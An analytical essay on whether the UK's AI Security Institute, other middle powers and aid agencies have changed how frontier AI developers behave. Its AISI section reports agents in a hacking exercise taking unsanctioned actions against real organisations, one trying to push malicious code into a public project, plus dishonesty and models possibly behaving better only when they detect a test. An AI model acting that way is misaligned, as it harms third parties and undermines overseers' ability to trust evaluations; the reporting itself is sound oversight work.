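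Developers have a good reason to cooperate with AISI, since they get skilled testing from people who work closely with Britain's cybersecurity agency. They may also hope that a government that views their work favourably will be slower to regulate it. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. If Parliament made testing compulsory, AISI would no longer depend on developers' goodwill, but its influence would rest on market power.

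### What the companies changed

The best evidence that AISI changes safeguards comes from the developers. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on the safeguards meant to stop its products from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to its policy enforcement, and further training for its filters. Anthropic wrote the same month that government testers had found a jailbreak that led it to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw.

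This is more convincing than the polite thanks developers usually give outsiders, because both companies admitted that their safeguards had flaws. They might have found these flaws later on their own. Both also credited the American government's testing centre, so Britain can claim only part of the credit. As with Gender Shades, the testers had found specific faults that the companies had good reason to fix.

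An accident in July 2026 led to a different kind of response. AISI was running a hacking exercise on seven models, with internet access and without the developers' filters. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

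The institute published its report on 4 August. Anthropic said in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), dated 9 September, that it planned to examine the records of the British tests too. On 23 October, the institute published a second report and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

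Anthropic could not have written that assessment without AISI's finding, so this is a clear case of a state prompting a developer it has no power over to publish something unflattering. It is weaker evidence that AISI made Anthropic more willing to publish such things, because on 30 July, five days before the institute's first report, Anthropic had already disclosed three break-ins by its models, which it found by searching about 141,000 of its own test records.

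It is also unclear how much the models have improved. When AISI (2026) replayed the scenario for its October report, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. The models may have become better behaved in general, or only when they detect a test. In September, the institute had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out this kind of attack in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, though OpenAI had had only weeks to act on the August report.

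The accident led AISI to change how it runs evaluations. It had allowed open internet access without live monitoring, and mistakes in its instructions had led some agents to conclude that they could not solve the task within the rules. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. These errors could have given developers an excuse to stop cooperating, but OpenAI still gave AISI a model to test before release that November.

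That model was GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the test, a simulated company network with strong defences. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Nobody was defending the network during the tests, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

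AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "critical" for hacking. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra critical and limited its strongest hacking features in September, and it gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at launch, about two weeks before AISI published, so the test confirmed a decision OpenAI had apparently already made. A developer's response would be much better evidence of AISI's influence if AISI had found a model more dangerous than its developer admitted.

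### Summits and the international report

Britain has also tried to influence developers by bringing governments and companies together. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Leading companies agreed there to let governments test models before release. AISI had begun such tests by February 2024. The first results it published for named models were for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024, and OpenAI's o1, in December.

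After Bletchley, developers began giving governments early access, and at the Seoul summit they promised safety policies. Britain could not force them to do either, but the American government could put pressure on them and wanted much the same things. Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to Washington. AISI also carried out both of the 2024 tests jointly with its American counterpart. Britain seems to have provided the occasion and much of the expertise, but it is hard to know whether the companies would have agreed if Washington had been indifferent.

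Later hosts moved the summits away from that focus, giving more attention to investment and the benefits of AI. In February 2025, Britain itself joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, suggests that the series may no longer play the role its founders intended, and that a narrower approach to security risks may be more practical.

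Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. More than 100 experts have contributed, and over 30 governments nominated members of its advisory panel. By design, the report does not recommend policies.

It is hard to name anything a frontier developer did differently because of the International AI Safety Report. That isn't surprising, as the report summarises existing research, much of which the developers did themselves. If demonstration works by giving a company new information, a summary of the literature should have little effect on the best-informed companies. The report is probably more useful to a small country's ministry that has no AI researchers of its own, which can start from a text other governments have accepted and spend its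 time on what to do about the risks.

### Institutes that copy each other

States have been readier than developers to copy AISI. Britain has signed agreements with institutes or governments in the United States, Canada, France, Australia and Germany. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that AISI's April test of Claude Mythos had made many countries "extremely interested" in working with the institute.

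The national institutes have belonged to an international network since 2024. Its members have tested AI agents together and met in Seoul in July 2026 to agree on good practice in evaluation. A shared method could eventually matter to developers, because a company would find it harder to dismiss one country's result as the product of an odd test if ten countries used the same test. So far, though, the network's work has been most useful to other testers.

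Governments can test a model whose weights are public without anyone's permission. AISI found in 2026 that two leading Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. These results are a useful warning to governments, but a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the findings can influence only its next release.

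Singapore has concentrated on writing guidance for companies. In 2022 it introduced AI Verify, a set of technical tests and process checks that companies can apply to their own systems. It published a framework for generative AI in 2024 and another for AI agents in January 2026. All three are voluntary and aimed mostly at businesses that build AI into their products. Google and Microsoft were among the first members of the foundation that maintains AI Verify, but membership doesn't require them to train or release models differently.

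Singapore also matched AI Verify to the American government's risk management framework, so that companies could satisfy both without duplicating work. This was sensible, but it left AI Verify with few unusual features for others to copy, so Singapore's influence is almost impossible to detect. AISI began something similar in October 2026, when it set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. It is too early to tell whether developers will adopt these practices.

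### The American order of June 2026

The government that hosts a developer can get results much faster. In early June 2026, Anthropic announced that it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), the American government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and Fable.

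On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such controls normally keep sensitive goods out of foreign hands. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, Brookings explains, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The models became available again on 1 July. The government also delayed the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

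Italy's 2023 order made ChatGPT unavailable only in Italy, while Washington's order made two models unavailable worldwide for 19 days. Washington's order also seems to have prompted Anthropic to create a public channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks.

The order also exposed a weakness in the British approach. AISI can find flaws in American models only while it has access to them, and a ban on all foreign access would cover AISI's testers unless Washington made an exception. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in late July, after the order had ended, but another order could stop that work even if Anthropic valued it.

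### Leicht's case against trying

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers can do little to influence how American and Chinese companies develop frontier AI. He wants AI safety advocates to stop asking middle powers to try, and to work instead on how these countries cope with AI.

Leicht mainly argues that foreign rules will fail once they become a serious burden. He thinks the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is well designed, but expects a developer that finds a requirement too annoying to enlist the American government against it. Foreign regulation worked better when few politicians were paying attention. European officials could write privacy law quietly, and companies had built their compliance systems before much opposition formed, but AI is now too prominent for that. He is even less hopeful about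 the United Nations, which he says has no real power over an issue when a major power objects.

He also thinks the attempt backfires. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as European imports, while governments in middle powers lose patience with advocates who ask them to use their limited influence on a global cause. Those advocates could be helping their own countries defend against criminals who use AI, or prepare for a future in which income moves from local workers to American companies that local governments can't easily tax. Talented people and money are limited, so work on one goal leaves less for the other.

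The June order supports Leicht's view of Washington. But most of his argument concerns leverage and treaties, and it applies much less well to testing. AISI doesn't threaten to close a market, and the companies take part because they benefit. Technical staff do most of the work with little public attention, and Leicht thinks foreign influence works best in roughly those conditions. The work also serves Britain's interests, since a government that knows what a model can do to a company network can warn its companies.

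Leicht could fairly answer that this influence is marginal. The documented changes are repaired safeguards and a published assessment, neither of which required a developer to delay a release or slow its research. Testing has improved how some models behave, but it has not given Britain a say in which models the companies build.

### The replies

The most ambitious reply is that Britain can turn its expertise into an international agreement. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, wants the group to agree on an AI compact in 2027. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI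 at Center* (2026).

AISI has already influenced this plan. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham quoted a letter from the institute while presenting his case to a parliamentary committee. AISI wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though this was highly uncertain. Two days earlier, Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A tester's findings can therefore reach developers through a head of government, a route few nonprofits have.

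Krasodomski adds that Britain needs the United States and China to take part, which concedes much of Leicht's argument. Burnham is choosing a forum that includes both countries, unlike the coalition that banned landmines. Any agreement would therefore cover the countries where the leading developers are, but either country could weaken it. In a broader assessment, Chatham House, the research institute that published Krasodomski's article, found that no international body had yet made substantial progress on global AI governance.

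Leicht assumes that developers will resist foreign rules, but Amodei has asked for a legally required wait before a new model helps to build its successor. This helps Burnham, because a British proposal for independent checks would not face united opposition from the industry, though Britain would still have to persuade Washington.

The Carnegie and Brookings analyses are more optimistic about middle powers, but their optimism rests on leverage. Winter-Levy sorts possible futures by how fast the best models improve and how far ahead they are of cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States will have the means and the motive to restrict access. A country would then be safest if it controlled some part of the supply chain that American companies couldn't do without. Such control is useful in almost every other future too.

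Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool their resources and use public purchasing to create a market for their own AI, especially in factories, hospitals and power grids. It accepts that access to the European market has changed how American technology companies behave, but argues that regulation without independent capability only manages dependence. Independence would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

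Both analyses are mainly about how middle powers can keep access to AI and a choice of suppliers. A country could achieve both without making any frontier developer more careful. Leicht would agree with much of this, and he accepts that middle powers might influence development again if they first became strong.

Britain's latest project shows how hard it is to build that strength without the developers' help. In October 2026 the government promised £100 million for a national laboratory that will use AI against biological threats. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources for it. Relying on the two companies for as much as two thirds of the laboratory's resources gives the government another reason to avoid quarrelling with them.

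## Have aid agencies changed what developers do?

Aid agencies have even less leverage over AI companies than middle powers do. These agencies include UN bodies such as UNICEF, governments' development agencies, humanitarian organisations, and foundations that fund work in poor countries. They can't shut AI companies out of a market, and they buy little AI. But they know a lot about people the leading models serve badly, such as Hausa speakers or clinic staff with no doctor to consult. They have tried to pass that knowledge on through guidance, language tests and field trials.

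There is very little public evidence that aid agencies have changed what frontier developers do. Developers announce partnerships with aid agencies and endorse their aims, but it is hard to find one that credits an aid agency with a change to a model, test or policy. The nearest examples are a set of African-language tests, which OpenAI itself funded, and some promises that Anthropic made in 2026.

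### UNICEF's guidance

Early on, UNICEF invited governments and businesses to pilot its draft guidance on AI and children, and published eight case studies of what worked and what didn't, according to its web page *AI for children*. The third edition of the guidance, from December 2025, has ten requirements and new material on AI companions, according to *UNICEF*, a summary by the UN information centre UNRIC. In June 2026, UNICEF published *When AI becomes a friend*, which has recommendations for companies that make or use chatbots.

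OpenAI's rules for teenagers do not show that UNICEF influenced the company. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The principles put teenagers' safety first and encourage them to seek help offline. UNICEF would probably approve, but so would most child psychologists. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) credits the American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft, and several other advisers, but not UNICEF.

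OpenAI also had more pressing reasons to act. eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* cites demands from lawmakers and bereaved parents, and lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides.

UNICEF's chatbot recommendations came too late to explain OpenAI's later proposals. In May 2026, a month before UNICEF published them, OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) asked for laws against chatbots that encourage emotional dependence or secrecy from parents. The blueprint names an Italian child helpline and an international children's coalition among OpenAI's partners, but again not UNICEF. It also argues that access to AI should be a right, but OpenAI sells AI and so has a commercial reason to argue this without UNICEF's influence.

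Companies may also find the guidance hard to apply. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) reports on a July workshop with 27 experts, including people from 14 unnamed businesses. The participants accepted the principles but struggled to turn them into product decisions, and asked for checklists, case studies and clearer standards. Some said companies had too little incentive to test for child safety before launch, since testing can delay the product and expose the company to lawsuits.

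This fits the prediction that specific norms spread more easily than vague ones. METR's safety-policy template specified what a developer should do if a model failed a particular test. One of UNICEF's ten requirements is to "create an enabling environment for child-centred AI", which is too vague for an engineer to test.

The Red Cross and the UN's humanitarian office have also published guidance on data and AI, but mainly for humanitarian workers, who may have to decide whether to put refugees' details into a commercial system. Developers' conduct is therefore a poor measure of whether the guidance works.

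### Tests in African languages

*IrokoBench* (2024) is a language test that covers 17 African languages, with human translations of school mathematics problems, general knowledge questions, and a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Part of its funding came from the Lacuna Fund, which Canada's International Development Research Centre co-founded with the Rockefeller Foundation and Google's charitable arm. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) also lists support for the test from Oracle, OpenAI, Google and Cohere, so aid money and company money were mixed from the start.

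OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes scores on a similar test in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. In *Uhura* (2024), Bayes, Azime and colleagues describe a fuller version that adds Zulu. They recruited translators through Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers who work on African languages, to translate school science questions and questions about common misconceptions.

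The scores show why such tests are useful. OpenAI found that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 26.1% on the Hausa science questions, about what guessing would achieve. Bayes and colleagues measured 75.5% for GPT-4o and 90.8% for the newer o1-preview. But on the questions about misconceptions, o1-preview averaged 69.3% in the African languages and 82.5% in English, so speakers of those languages were still more likely to get false answers.

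A frontier developer's system card drew on Masakhane's expertise, but no aid agency seems to have paid for the work. OpenAI funded the datasets and provided free use of its models, and three of its staff were co-authors.

Anthropic has also used tests from other companies. In a 2025 table of Claude's language skills, Anthropic relied on translations that OpenAI had commissioned, which included Swahili and Yoruba. In February 2026, in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reported results on Global MMLU, a knowledge test in 42 languages from the AI company Cohere's research arm, and on a test of Indian languages from AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. It did not use *IrokoBench*. These are some of its Global MMLU results:

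| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9% | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| Swahili | 87.0% | 90.6% | 88.7% |
| Yoruba | 80.3% | 86.2% | 82.4% |
| Igbo | 76.7% | 88.1% | 85.3% |

Anthropic acknowledged that Claude's weaknesses were concentrated in African languages and said it was working on them. People who build such tests hope for this response, but Anthropic may also have had a competitive reason for it, since Google's and OpenAI's models did better in all three African languages in the table.

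The reporting has since become less useful. In its September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic published only an average across the 42 languages, 94.0%. A shortfall of 16 points in Igbo alone would lower that average by less than 0.4 points, so readers can't tell whether Claude has caught up in Igbo.

### A safety net in Nairobi's clinics

The best-documented field trial took place at Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of its patients. Penda gave these officers an AI tool in February 2024 (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). They had to press a button to get its comments on their notes, and did so in only about 60% of visits.

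In January 2025 Penda rebuilt the tool, called AI Consult, to run in the background. OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes whenever a clinician finishes a section. A green signal means no concerns, a yellow one offers advice the clinician may ignore, and a red one is a warning the clinician must read before continuing.

The tool took many small changes to get right. In early testing, dismissing one red warning could set off another check and another warning, so engineers broke the loop. The tool was also interrupting too often, so Penda made it more lenient about gaps in a patient's history but kept the red warning for missing vital signs.

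Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and most of the others at Penda, so there was good reason to run a more independent trial.

The Gates Foundation paid for a trial of AI Consult, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, as they report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

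Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show that patients recovered better with the tool. It was large enough to detect a halving of failures but could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

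The tool improved clinicians' work. Independent doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI Consult. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. The doctors also checked 1,000 red warnings and considered 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

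It is much less clear that anything changed at OpenAI. The company gave Penda computing credits and technical advice while Penda developed AI Consult, but Penda had already chosen OpenAI's model, and OpenAI had no role in the Gates-funded trial. The improvements Korom and colleagues describe were to Penda's software and instructions, which would also work with another company's model.

OpenAI similarly concludes from its work with Penda that the main problem is now the gap between what models can do and how people use them. If so, the findings are mostly useful to clinics and their software suppliers, and give OpenAI little reason to change its model.

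The trial doesn't explain OpenAI's health testing either, because OpenAI released its main health test, HealthBench, in May 2025, before either study's results were published. OpenAI built the test with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's Rahul Arora worked on both HealthBench and the first Penda study, so Penda's experience may have informally influenced the test. Anthropic now reports HealthBench scores too, so it took its health test from a competitor, much as it did with languages. If a developer began reporting patients' outcomes from randomised trials in its system cards, that would be much better evidence that the Gates-funded trial had changed how companies evaluate their models.

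### What the Gates Foundation has been promised

The Gates Foundation now works directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. In January 2026 OpenAI and the foundation committed $50 million in funding, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 clinics in African countries by 2028, starting in Rwanda. In May Anthropic and the foundation announced a $200 million partnership. Anthropic said it would provide credits and engineering help, and that its team for such projects also develops public health datasets and tests for anyone to use.

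The Anthropic agreement comes closer to changing a product. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million* reports that Anthropic will make Claude better at answering questions about particular crops and will release crop datasets and tests. The partners will also support collecting African-language data that any developer can use.

Even if Anthropic keeps these promises, the foundation won't deserve all the credit. Three months before the announcement, Anthropic had already said it was working on its weaker languages. The crop improvements would be better evidence of the foundation's influence, because a company that sells mainly to businesses has little other reason to study smallholder farming, and outsiders could use the public tests to check whether Claude had improved. The foundation also brings money, so its influence wouldn't come from demonstration alone.

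### Small customers who depend on gifts

Penda's costs show how little buying power this kind of work has. The network records about 1,000 visits a day, so at 4 cents a visit the model would cost it about $15,000 a year. A thousand clinics as busy as Penda's would together pay about $0.9 million for the same tool, so losing them all would barely affect a frontier developer's revenue.

Aid budgets are shrinking too. Adegoke (2026) notes in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* that the program launched about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American aid agency. An agency that has lost its funding can't easily pay for tests or trials and has more reason to accept a developer's help.

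Researchers who rely on that help may avoid publishing findings that could cost them access. Adan and colleagues point out that a company can withdraw its credits, whereas a grant usually stays with the researchers for the period it covers. In the twelve African projects they studied, teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, funding or model access behind them were at most partly independent. Aid agencies therefore have good reason to pay for testing even if developers offer to do it for free.

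### Influence that nobody would see

Aid agencies may have had more influence than developers' documents suggest, because they mostly pay other people to do the work. Few people who use *IrokoBench* will associate it with the Canadian government, which helped fund it. Some researchers, including David Adelani and Israel Abebe Azime, worked on both *IrokoBench* and *Uhura*, the test that OpenAI paid for. Donors may therefore have helped to train and connect the researchers whom OpenAI later needed, although nobody has shown that OpenAI would otherwise have struggled to find them.

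Joint funding makes it even harder to assign credit. Microsoft, the Gates Foundation, Google's charitable arm and Masakhane together chose a recent group of African-language projects. If one of these projects improves a Microsoft or Google model, that company will have both funded the work and benefited from it.

Aid agencies' largest hidden effect could be on training data. Any company training a new model can download a public dataset in Yoruba or Hausa. Some of the rapid improvement in African languages since GPT-3.5 may come from text that aid agencies paid people to collect, but larger models and better training methods could also explain it. Frontier developers could help settle the question by naming the language datasets they use, but they have been reluctant to publish their sources.
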